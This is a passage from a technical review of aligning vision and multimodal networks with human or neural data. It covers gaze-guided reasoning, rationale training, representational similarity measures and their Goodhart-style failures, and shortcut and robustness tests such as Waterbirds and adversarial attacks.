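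The Shuffled condition used the Gaze-All format with fixations from the wrong example. Alignment fell from 1.04 to 0.01, but accuracy barely changed, from 55.9% to 55.8%. The accuracy result may not hold for GGR, which could ignore unhelpful fixations. A separate table of GGR variants includes a shuffled one with 63.4% accuracy and an alignment of 0.68, but does not specify how the researchers shuffled it. If they again swapped fixations between examples, accuracy with the right fixations was about two points higher than with the wrong ones, but only 1.1 points higher than with none. Neither shuffled version went through reinforcement learning.

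After reinforcement learning, GGR and No-Gaze tied at 68.8%, so gaze gave no lasting advantage in average accuracy on these benchmarks. Even GGR's earlier lead of 1.1 points is uncertain, because the reported margins of error cover repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs. Results still differed by task, with No-Gaze leading by 2.2 points on one counting benchmark and GGR leading by 2.3 on one search benchmark.

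GGR and No-Gaze were equally accurate, but they may not work in the same way. For 1,500 questions, the researchers had another AI model check one randomly chosen coordinate from each answer and the claim attached to it. The claim was correct and the coordinate was on or near its target in 74.9% of GGR's answers and 70.5% of No-Gaze's. GGR's higher rate could help someone who wants to check the model's reasoning. The experiment did not test whether GGR is also more robust, since none of the benchmarks deliberately broke a shortcut that the model had learned in training.

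Gaze alignment can also increase without gaze data. No-Gaze was never given human fixations, yet its alignment rose from 0.71 to 0.99 during reinforcement learning. A model that learns to find the evidence for correct answers tends to focus on the same parts of the image as people do, because both need that evidence to answer.

### Reasoning like people or writing like them

GGR learns from written reasoning, as do language models trained on people's explanations. The usual loss for such training has one term for each word the model has to predict. If a one-word label comes with a 30-word explanation, 30 of the 31 terms are for the explanation. A model can therefore reduce the loss a lot by learning how explanations usually sound, even if it gets no better at choosing the label.

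This seems to have happened in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), which concerns harmful messages that arise from combining an image with text. A model trained only on labels scored 90.0 out of 100 on one dataset and 74.2 on another, while one trained on labels and rationales scored 78.4 and 38.3. In one example, a picture of a printer came with the phrase "look like a million bucks". The model wrote a fluent rationale that mentioned both but took them to be about financial empowerment. It missed the reference to counterfeiting and classified the message as harmless.

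Other tasks give more favourable results. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports that rationales help considerably on some difficult tasks but help less, or distract the model, on simpler ones. *MUSE* (2026) trained models to propose solutions to scientific problems, with or without the reasons for each solution. One model averaged 3.8 out of 10 for novelty when trained with reasons and 3.1 when trained without them. But it had scored 4.2 before either kind of training, so the reasons only reduced a loss of novelty. A second model showed no significant difference between the two kinds of training.

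Comparing a model's explanations with people's does not show how the model reached its answer. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), the average explanations of a fine-tuned model and of people had a similarity of 0.99 to 1, but the researchers calculated this from the texts alone. Explanations can also improve a model's answers for reasons other than their logic. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), models received prompts containing examples with explanations. Swapping the explanations between examples of the same task had mixed effects and occasionally helped slightly, while explanations from other tasks consistently made the models less accurate. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a task's vocabulary and format rather than from the argument for a particular answer.

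Sarch's group found that GGR's written reasoning described more exploration of the image than No-Gaze's and less checking of results. These counts describe what the model wrote rather than what it did internally. The researchers also give examples in which the model's attention fell on the right part of the image as it wrote the coordinates. But they measured this attention in a single layer, which Ferreira's results show can be misleading. A stronger test would be to change a step in the written reasoning, such as the number of people counted so far, and let the model continue. If it still gave its original answer, that step probably had little to do with how the model reached it.

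## Choosing a similarity measure, and how optimizing it misleads

Training a network to match human or neural data usually improves its score on the similarity measure used as the training target. A higher score is weak evidence that the network's representations have become more human-like in general, because every measure leaves something out and training can raise the score without improving what it omits. When people optimize a measure, it often stops tracking what they wanted it to measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

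### Four measures and what they leave out

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages. Most research on representational alignment uses a few families of these measures. In the formulas below, X holds the responses of the reference (such as a brain) and Y holds those of the model. Each matrix has one row per image and one column per neuron or feature, and each column has mean zero. The similarity matrices are S = XXᵀ for the reference and T = YYᵀ for the model.

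Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method behind Kriegeskorte's comparison of monkeys and humans, correlates the two similarity matrices. A common version ranks all pairs of images from least to most similar in each system and correlates the ranks:

ρ = corr(rank(S_ij), rank(T_ij)), with each pair counted once

The score depends only on the order of the pairs, not on how large the differences between them are. A tiny difference in similarity, which may be noise, can change the ranks as much as a large one.

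Linear regression finds the matrix of weights B that best predicts the reference from the model. Its score is the share of the reference's variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖²/‖X‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The weights can undo any stretching of the model's features, as in the earlier example with two neurons. They can also be zero for features that don't help, so a model pays no price for containing many things that the reference lacks. If a model has at least as many features as there are images, regression can generally fit any reference perfectly, even random numbers. Researchers therefore test the weights on new images and often penalize large weights, a variant called ridge regression.

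Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing networks, does not allow such flexible fitting. Its most common form is the cosine between the two similarity matrices:

CKA = Σ_ij S_ij T_ij / √(Σ_ij S_ij² · Σ_ij T_ij²)

Rotating the feature space, or multiplying all features by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching one feature more than the others changes it.

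Angular Procrustes rotates or reflects the model's points until they fit the reference's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining angle:

c = max_Q ⟨X, YQ⟩/(‖X‖·‖Y‖)

score = 1 − (2/π)·arccos c

Here Q is any rotation or reflection, and ⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in X and YQ. The second line rescales the angle so that 1 means a perfect match. Like CKA, this measure does not change with rotation or overall scale.

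An invented example shows how much results can differ between measures. The reference has two independent components. The first, with a variance of 9, separates mushrooms from berries, and the second, with a variance of 1, separates edible from poisonous items. Model A captures only the first, while Model B captures both but exaggerates the second.

| Image | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
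| Edible mushroom | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Poisonous mushroom | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (3, −3) |
| Edible berry | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 3) |
| Poisonous berry | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (−3, −3) |

Because the components are independent, CKA depends only on their variances. Model A's CKA is (9 × 9)/(√(9² + 1²) × 9) = 9/√82, or about 0.99. Its Procrustes c is 9/√(10 × 9), or 0.949, which gives a rescaled score of about 0.80.

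| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Linear regression (R²) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Model A responds identically to edible and poisonous mushrooms, so no classifier could tell them apart using its features, while a classifier using model B's features could do so easily. CKA and Procrustes still give model A the higher score, because model B distorts the distances between images. Regression gives model B the higher score, but model A's score of 0.90 doesn't reveal that the missing tenth of the variance is what distinguishes edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

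### High scores without the task information

Cloos's group tested whether something similar happens with real neural data. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys, using one measure at a time. The five sets of recordings came from brain areas involved in vision, decisions and movement. At each stage, they trained a simple classifier, or decoder, to read information about the monkeys' task from the optimized numbers.

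In two of the datasets, monkeys saw moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the colour or the direction of motion. Which one they had to report could be decoded from the recordings. On one of these datasets, recorded in the frontal eye field, random numbers optimized to match the recordings under CKA or ordinary regression reached scores near 1, but the decoder did worse on them than on the recordings. Testing the regression on held-out conditions and penalizing large weights did not reliably solve the problem.

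Some optimized datasets, however, encoded the task even more clearly than the recordings did, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. No single score counted as good across measures and datasets. The researchers noted the score at which the decoder had recovered about 90% of the task information. On the other dot-task dataset, from prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. With Procrustes, a score above 0.5 might be good on that dataset, but on the frontal eye field data the score had to exceed 0.8.

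The measures also ranked networks that had learned the monkeys' task in different orders, and gave conflicting results on whether those networks resembled the recordings more closely than simple baselines did. One baseline kept only each neuron's average activity over time and removed every difference between experimental conditions.

### Why large components come first

Cloos and colleagues explain these results by how each measure weights the components of the data. Suppose the reference's components have variances v₁, v₂ and so on, and a model matches all of them except component k, which it replaces with noise of the same variance. The scores are then approximately

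CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} v_i² / Σ_i v_i²

c ≈ Σ_{i≠k} v_i / Σ_i v_i

where c is the quantity inside the Procrustes score. CKA squares the variances, so a component with nine times the variance counts 81 times as much. In the mushroom example, replacing the edible–poisonous component with noise leaves CKA at 81/82, or 0.99. It reduces c to 0.9 and the Procrustes score to 0.71.

Optimization changes the data in whatever direction raises the score fastest. At first, that is mainly toward the largest component, and the CKA score may be close to 1 before the small components have much influence. Procrustes captures them earlier, partly because the arccos function is steep near 1. When its input c rises from 0.99 to 1, the rescaled score rises from 0.91 to 1, so small remaining errors still affect the score. If all components have about the same variance, the measures capture them at similar stages.

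The researchers then replaced the recordings with random numbers whose components had the same variances. The random data predicted well the score at which optimization captured each component of the real recordings. The order in which optimization captures components therefore depends mostly on the spread of their variances, and hardly on what they mean.

Variance is a poor guide to importance. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), how strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how complex the feature is and when the network learned it. In one demonstration, small networks each learned to output two features of varying difficulty. These biases distorted the pattern of RSA scores, which should have been highest between networks trained on the same two features. A difficult distinction that matters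 to people could therefore account for little of the variance in both the network and the brain.

Cloos's group tested which pairs of scores can occur together by optimizing random numbers toward a chosen value of each measure at once. On the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse. The weighting explains this result, because a high Procrustes score requires a close match on nearly all of the variance, including the large components that determine CKA. Matching only those large components gives a high CKA score but can leave many errors that lower the Procrustes score. The researchers showed this for only one dataset, so it may not hold in every setting.

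Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of measure. A common version of RSA compares matrices of distances between images, and its scores were mostly independent of CKA scores on the same kind of test. Centering the distance matrices first made the two measures equivalent. An RSA score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed.

### Moving the score without changing the function

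CKA can also be low when two networks do the same job. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copied a network's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the copy, they moved a group of images far from the others, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and the copy quickly fell to zero, although the same linear classifier could classify more than 90% of the images correctly in both.

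This happens because the gap between the moved group and the rest dominates the copy's similarity matrix, so the original relationships among the images hardly affect the score. Moving one image far enough has the same effect. The researchers proved that, as the distance grows, CKA approaches a limit roughly inversely proportional to the number of images. A single unusual image can therefore make two nearly identical systems look unrelated.

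Davari and colleagues then trained a network to reach whatever CKA scores they chose. Their loss was

L_distill + λ·L_map

where L_distill keeps the network's answers close to its original ones and L_map penalizes differences from a target table of CKA scores between its layers. This has the same form as a task loss with a human-alignment term. The researchers raised λ while accuracy held up and lowered it when accuracy fell too far.

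The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. Making its first and last layers highly similar reduced accuracy only to 85.4%, and so did making all its layers dissimilar. The researchers also produced tables that formed pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In a network whose layers they had made similar, they found that a set of images from one class had moved away from all the others. They had not explicitly trained the network to do this, but their theory predicts that this kind of change will alter CKA.

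The researchers do not reject CKA, and they point out that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But a developer who includes CKA in the loss is optimizing it directly. Some of the improvement could then come from shifting the representations of a few images, with no change in how the network reaches its answers.

High CKA scores can be just as uninformative. Davari's group compared a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. In the early layers, both had quite high CKA with the properly trained network, even though the three networks' filters looked completely different and their features were not equally useful for classification. An untrained convolutional network can score about as high on CKA as a trained one because the architecture and the images alone create some shared structure.

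*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes choosing similarity measures by how well they track differences in function. One of its tests removes small components from a network's representations and trains a classifier on what remains. CKA changed little even when the removal made the classifier significantly less accurate. Overall, Procrustes did better across the paper's tests. However, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reviews such comparisons and reports that no measure consistently performed best.

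*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, using a measure that defines similarity relative to a family of simple mappings, such as rotations. As the similarity score approached 1, so did the probability that two representations supported almost equally accurate predictions, although the two representations in many low-scoring pairs also worked equally well. This is consistent with the other findings because the guarantee applies only as the score becomes perfect, and the measure is not CKA. Real comparisons with brains fall far short of a perfect score.

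### Shortcuts that produce a human-like matrix

A similarity score depends on the test images as well as the systems being compared. Suppose a test set contains cows and sheep in fields, and cars and trucks on roads. A network that detects only the background will group the cows with the sheep and the cars with the trucks, much as people do. Its similarity matrix may match the human one even though the network relies on the kind of shortcut that the human data were supposed to discourage.

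In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built an extreme case of this. They added one coloured pixel to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that revealed the class. The distances between the positions matched how far apart a normally trained network placed the classes. If that network placed cats near dogs, the cat pixel would also be near the dog pixel.

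Networks trained on these altered images classified them perfectly but were close to chance when the pixel was missing. When the pixel was present, their RSA scores with the normal network were nearly as high as those between two normal networks. The scores were much lower for networks trained with pixels in unrelated positions. Since the networks relied on the pixel in every version, the high scores came from how the pixels were arranged.

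The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque IT, a late visual area, and used a small patch in place of the pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the RSA score of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The score again fell significantly when the patches were in other positions.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that the same problem can arise with ordinary photographs, which contain no patches deliberately placed to produce it, because natural categories have a hierarchy that can align several features at once. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble airplanes in shape, colour and texture. A network that relies on texture could therefore produce much the same matrix as a person who relies on shape. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetries among the test images as another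 possible confound.

### Predicting in both directions

Many comparisons with brains use regression in only one direction, from the network to the neurons. Suppose the recorded neurons respond only to an animal's shape, and a network has one feature for shape and an independent one for grass. The network predicts the neurons perfectly, because regression gives the grass feature a weight of zero. In the other direction, the neurons predict the shape feature perfectly and the grass feature not at all, for an average of 50%. A response-prediction loss, like those used with monkey and EEG data, measures only the first direction, so it does not directly penalize the grass feature.

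In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used recordings from macaque IT to test how well models predict neurons and how well neurons predict the units in models. The images included 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of objects against varied backgrounds and 300 that showed the same objects as drawings or in other styles, according to *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), York University's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Models that predicted the neurons well explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but often contained units whose activity the neurons could not predict.

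To check whether this asymmetry is an artefact of the method, Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's. Prediction worked about equally well in both directions, which is good but not conclusive evidence of a real mismatch. The recordings cover a small sample of IT, so a feature that the recorded neurons cannot predict might still exist in cells that nobody recorded.

The mismatch also matters for behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) divided a network's units into those that matched the brain best and those that matched it worst. The best-matching units predicted more accurately how well humans and macaques told objects apart. So a network can get a high score from a minority of its units while the rest work differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* makes a related criticism of alignment measures in general. Small, unrepresentative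 groups of neurons or units can produce similar results when researchers decode information from them, so a match doesn't establish that two systems share the same circuits.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to improve reverse predictivity through training. They used SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph. Their loss had an extra term that controlled how quickly the variance of the network's components declines, according to the approximate rule

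v_i ∝ i^(−α)

The tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance if α is 1, but only about 3% if α is 1.5. The extra term was λ|α − α̂|, where α̂ is the target. The researchers first set the target to about 1, a value earlier work had reported for visual cortex, and also tried others. They used neural data only to evaluate the finished networks.

In the networks with the highest α, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%. The researchers combined the two directions in a score that is low whenever either direction is low:

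2FR/(F + R)

where F is forward and R is reverse predictivity. This score rose from about 20% to 31%. Forward predictivity fell, however. The paper calls the reduction modest, but its figures for the other two scores imply a fall from roughly 60% to roughly 33%.

The networks with higher α also spread their variance over fewer dimensions, so the gain may have come from losing features that the recorded neurons don't represent. In the earlier example, deleting the grass feature would raise reverse predictivity from 50% to 100%, though the network would have learned nothing new about the brain. Deleting a feature that distinguishes edible from poisonous mushrooms would raise the score just as much if the recorded neurons did not represent it. Reverse predictivity is therefore as subject to Goodhart's law as the other measures, and a combined score only partly guards against this. The result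 also comes from a single type of network and one set of recordings.

### A procedure for training and testing

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each one to the kind of similarity it quantifies. For someone who trains a network on human or neural data, the evidence above suggests these steps:

1. **Choose the distinctions that matter before training.** Check that a simple classifier can read them from the reference data, and check afterwards that it can read them from the network. This would expose model A in the mushroom example immediately, whatever its CKA score.
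2. **Train on one measure and judge on others.** The others should have different weaknesses. Procrustes is a demanding check on a network trained with CKA, but CKA adds little for a network trained with Procrustes if a high score on the second implies a high score on the first. Regression in both directions can reveal missing features and extra ones.
3. **Compare the scores with baselines.** Useful ones are the network before alignment, an untrained network, a network trained on shuffled data, and the agreement between two halves of the recorded neurons or two groups of people. Optimizing random numbers toward the same reference, as Cloos's group did, gives a sense of how high a score can be before the important distinctions appear.
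4. **Use new images that separate features which occurred together in training.** For a suspected background shortcut, these could be cows on beaches and cars in fields. In Dujmović's experiments, removing the patch was enough to reveal that the network relied on it.
5. **Compare behaviour that the training did not target.** Networks with high RSA scores still fail to account for most vision experiments in psychology, as *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* points out. Suitable tests include which images a network confuses, how its accuracy changes as parts of an object disappear, and whether it is uncertain where people hesitate. The AligNet researchers ran a test of the last kind when they compared their students' uncertainty with people's response times.

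## Testing for robustness and shortcut use

A network is robust if it stays accurate when its inputs change in ways that would not trouble a person. There are many such changes, and a network can be robust to some but not others. Testing a cow classifier on noisy photographs, for example, reveals little about whether it relies on grass, because the grass is still visible. A test for a shortcut needs inputs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

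### What the common tests change

Corruption tests add noise, blur, fog or similar distortions to ordinary photographs, usually at several levels of severity. They measure how much a network depends on details that the distortion destroys. The average score can hide large differences between distortions. For example, Safarani's network trained with monkey data handled noise better but showed no overall gain on weather effects. Corruption tests also leave objects against their usual backgrounds, so most shortcuts still work.

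The BREEDS benchmarks change the subtypes in each class between training and testing, while keeping image quality the same. A network that does well has learned something the subtypes share, but this could still be a shortcut. For example, a network that identifies cattle by detecting grass can still succeed if the new breeds also stand in pastures.

Some papers call the hard photographs in ImageNet-A "natural adversarial examples", although they are unaltered. Models may fail on them for many reasons, so we can't tell from a higher score, such as AligNet's, which weakness the training corrected.

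Shape–texture conflict tests use images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People choose the shape about 96% of the time. The usual measure, shape bias, is the percentage of shape choices among the images for which a network chose either the shape or the texture. If a network gives the shape's label for 100 images out of 1,000, the texture's label for 50, and some other label for the rest, its shape bias is 67%, although it recognized the shape in only 10% of the images. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite evidence that removing fine detail from an ordinary classifier's inputs reproduces part of the high shape bias of image-generating models. A network can therefore score higher because it has lost texture information, without getting better at recognizing shapes.

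### Worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds, a dataset that combines cut-out photographs of birds with new backgrounds, tests for a known shortcut, which is using the background to classify the bird. In the training images, landbirds mostly appear on land and waterbirds on water. The test images include all four combinations of bird type and background. Researchers report accuracy for each combination, and the lowest is called the worst-group accuracy.

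Overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy on a small group of images is poor. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test images show a bird on its usual background and 50 show one on the other background. A network that correctly classifies 930 of the first group and 20 of the second has an overall accuracy of 95%, but its accuracy on the second group is 40%. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the network appears to be following the background.

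Worst-group accuracy covers only predefined groups, so it cannot reveal an unsuspected shortcut. It is also imprecise when the group is small. With 50 images and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about seven percentage points. A group can also score badly because its birds are hard to recognize on any background, so comparing accuracy for the same kind of bird on both backgrounds is a better measure of how much the background matters.

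### Weak and adapted attacks

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the input that fools the network. The search can miss such changes even when they exist, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the network's true robustness. Stronger attacks miss fewer of these changes and so lower the limit.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four networks trained on adversarial examples. The study used two attacks, PGD with 100 steps and AutoAttack, which is a standard combination of several attacks. Both could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

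| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The differences between the attacks are modest here, but they can be much larger if a defence interferes with the attacker's search. PGD follows the gradient of the network's loss. If a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, raising a pixel from 0.51 to 0.52 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network looks robust, but raising the pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and a few such changes may be enough to make it misclassify the image. This problem is called gradient obfuscation.

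An adapted attack takes the defence into account. In this example, the attacker could calculate the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, then test the resulting changes on the complete network. The attacker could also search without gradients, by trying many changes and keeping the most damaging. If accuracy collapses, the defence had only hidden the network's weakness. Otherwise, the evidence for robustness is stronger, though a better attack may still exist.

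Even real robustness to attacks does not mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik's group paired the four networks and assigned each member of a pair a different target, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary search then adjusted the input to an image generator until each network was confident that the image showed its own target. Sixty people judged the resulting 1,008 images, and ten of them chose between the two labels for each image. Each network agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority judgment of other people predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

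The average agreement of about 50% follows from the design, because the two networks gave opposite answers on every image and each human choice had to match exactly one of them. None of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others, which is more informative. Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

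### Human-like models without human training data

If human-like representations make networks robust, models that happen to be more human-like should be more robust. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared the representations of 491 ImageNet classifiers with people's similarity ratings of Peterson's photographs. They then trained simple classifiers on each model's features, using one to 80 examples of each new class. The five models most aligned with people learned best, followed by the five least aligned, and the five closest to average alignment did worst.

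Their explanation for this U-shaped pattern comes from information theory. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like the dog than the car?" The student interprets the answers using its own representation, which disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction ε of these questions. Each answer then carries

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

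bits of useful information. If ε is 0.1, C is 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 answers per useful bit. At 0.3 it needs about 8.4, and at 0.5 the answers are useless. But at 0.9, C is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that nine answers in ten are wrong for it can reverse them all.

This argument implies that the low point of the U is at 50% disagreement, but in the experiments it was at the average alignment of the 491 models, which may not correspond to 50% disagreement. The left side of the U may also have a simpler cause. Models in the BEiT family all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so something else about their design or training could explain both.

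The extremes also differed on the harder images of ImageNet-A. By one measure of alignment, the most aligned models averaged 59.9% accuracy, those with average alignment 10.3% and the least aligned 30.9%. Across all 491 models, however, accuracy was only weakly correlated with squared distance from average alignment (0.11 to 0.24 on ImageNet-A and two sets of drawings and other renditions). *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports a simpler pattern, in which agreement with human brain activity, agreement with other models and generalization were all positively associated. Neither comparison establishes that alignment causes better generalization, because the models differ in many other ways.

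Chang Ortega and colleagues avoided many of these differences by varying only the mix of classification and image modelling within each experiment. The two goals come from the identity

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

For an image x with label y, the first term on the right is the classification goal and the second is the generative goal. The generative share, α, ranged from 0 to 1. On each of the six benchmarks, the most human-like network had an intermediate α, but no single value was best on all of them. The best α went from about 0.3 for agreement with ClickMe maps to 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty.

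Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached almost 0.7 in the best mixed networks. The researchers suggest that a classifier can often rely on local texture, whereas a network that models whole images has to represent how their parts fit together. The purely generative network had not learned to classify, so its shape bias meant little. The experiment is good evidence that the training objective can change how much a network relies on texture. It does not establish that becoming more human-like makes a network more robust, since changing α could affect similarity to humans and robustness separately.

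Another possibility is that human-like features are the ones most models learn. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reduced the similarity structure of each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. People could find no common theme in the images for 78% of the least shared dimensions but only 4% of the most shared. The most shared dimensions tended to group images by kind of object, such as animals or food. Models with more shared dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76.

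The group then compared nine AligNet models with their original versions. AligNet training increased sharing in eight of the nine, and the average score rose from 0.203 to 0.258. Accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%, as expected, because AligNet trains for it. The increase in sharing is more interesting because AligNet does not train for it directly. But shared features can still be shortcuts. If most photo collections show cows on grass, many models may learn to associate the two. Sharing had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy.

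Networks can become more human-like without training on human responses. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, trained a model to learn thousands of new tasks from short sequences of images. The transformed image features predicted human similarity judgments and activity in higher visual areas better than the original features. The tasks came from the internal features of CLIP, which learned from captions, so human concepts still influenced the training indirectly. The evaluation used five datasets to measure agreement with human behaviour and brain activity, but it did not test robustness.

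### Language guidance on known shortcuts

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how a different human-derived signal affects shortcut use. Its explicit method describes each class in words and uses a language model to calculate how similar the descriptions are. An extra loss term then makes the image network's similarity matrix more like the one calculated from the descriptions. The implicit method passes the image features through part of a frozen language model before classification, without an extra loss term.

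Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used a version of CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The task was to tell men from women, and in the training images most blonde people were women and most others were men. The table gives accuracy for each group.

| Test group | Labels only | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
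| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Non-blonde men | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Blonde women | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Non-blonde women | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |

Both methods improved accuracy in every group, but they did not clearly reduce the influence of the background on Waterbirds. The difference in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land was 64 percentage points with labels only, 65 with explicit guidance and 67 with implicit guidance. For landbirds, the difference between backgrounds fell from 55 points with labels only to 49 with explicit guidance and 51 with implicit guidance. Even with implicit guidance, the network misclassified four fifths of the waterbirds on land. On the faces, the influence of hair colour decreased. The corresponding difference for women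 fell from 64 points with labels only to 48 with explicit guidance and 43 with implicit guidance.

The content of the descriptions was probably not responsible for most of this improvement. With only two classes, the explicit method's target matrix contains a 1 for any two images of the same class and one other number for every other pair. The matrix contains no information about hair or faces, but training with it pulls the few blonde men in the training data toward the other men, whatever the descriptions contain. Consistent with this, Gowda and colleagues found that mismatched descriptions still raised overall accuracy on the faces from 61.3% to 68.9%, compared with 72.1% for the correct ones.

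The study tested robustness only with a ten-step PGD attack. The explicit method beat ordinary training at every attack strength, while the implicit method did worse than ordinary training against small changes and better against large ones. The frozen language block might make the network's gradients less useful to an attacker, so only a stronger or adapted attack could show whether the implicit method's advantage is real.

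### Which tests the human-data methods have faced

Researchers have mostly tested methods based on similarity judgments on new or difficult images. The main AligNet experiments used BREEDS and ImageNet-A, and supplementary ones added blurred and noisy photographs. The main results do not include adversarial attacks, shape–texture conflicts or groups like those in Waterbirds. AligNet regrouped lizards with other animals, which suggests that the network relies less on texture and background, but testing whether these cues still affect its answers would require images in which they point to the wrong class.

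Researchers have tested attention methods more directly, mainly in games and robotics. GABRIL was tested with an on-screen symbol that showed the previous action, and Sun's robot models with irrelevant objects in the scene. Both improved on ordinary training. The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. The neural harmonizer's main results measure accuracy on ImageNet and on partly hidden images, where shortcuts can still lead to the right answer. Chang Ortega's shape–texture results do not test attention methods, because those networks had not learned from attention maps.

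Studies that train networks with brain data have mostly tested robustness to distortions and adversarial attacks. Their extra loss terms are not needed after training, so the finished network usually has no special component that would hide its gradients. Adapting the attack to such a component therefore matters less here than for a defence like rounding, although a weak attack can still exaggerate the gain in robustness. These results do not establish whether recordings from a mouse, a monkey or a person make a classifier less dependent on backgrounds.

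To compare the signals directly, researchers could train the same network on Waterbirds with each kind of signal and report accuracy for all four combinations of bird type and background. The human or neural data would need to include birds on unusual backgrounds, or they would be as ambiguous as the labels about whether the bird or the background matters.

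## Checking that the human data caused the gain

A network can pass a test on which a known shortcut fails even if the human data did not cause its success. Adding a human-alignment term changes several things about training at once, and most of them would change in the same way if the data had nothing to do with people.

The extra term can prevent overfitting. A network trained on a second objective as well is less able to memorize its training examples, so it may do better on new ones. Researchers call this effect regularization, and a simple penalty on large parameters can also produce it. The term can also smooth the network, so that its representations change less when an image changes slightly. This makes the network more robust to noise and small adversarial changes, whatever the target was. If the targets come from another trained network, as in AligNet, the student can also learn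 what the teacher learned from its own training data. Adding the term often means training on extra images too, such as the ImageNet photographs that Li's group used alongside CIFAR-10.

Researchers can test these rival explanations with control runs, which remove or replace the human content and leave the rest of the training unchanged. If accuracy rises by five points with the real data and by four with a control, only the one-point difference is evidence that the human content mattered.

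### Attention maps that did not have to be right

The strongest case against a human-data method comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Models often answer from the question alone. If most yes/no answers in training are "no", a model can do well by answering "no" without using the image. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this shortcut because its training and test sets have different answer frequencies. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in testing.

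Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by eight to ten percentage points. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each region of the image. HINT penalizes the model when it ranks the regions differently from the human attention maps that Das's group collected. SCR can use people's written explanations to identify the important regions. It penalizes the model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one.

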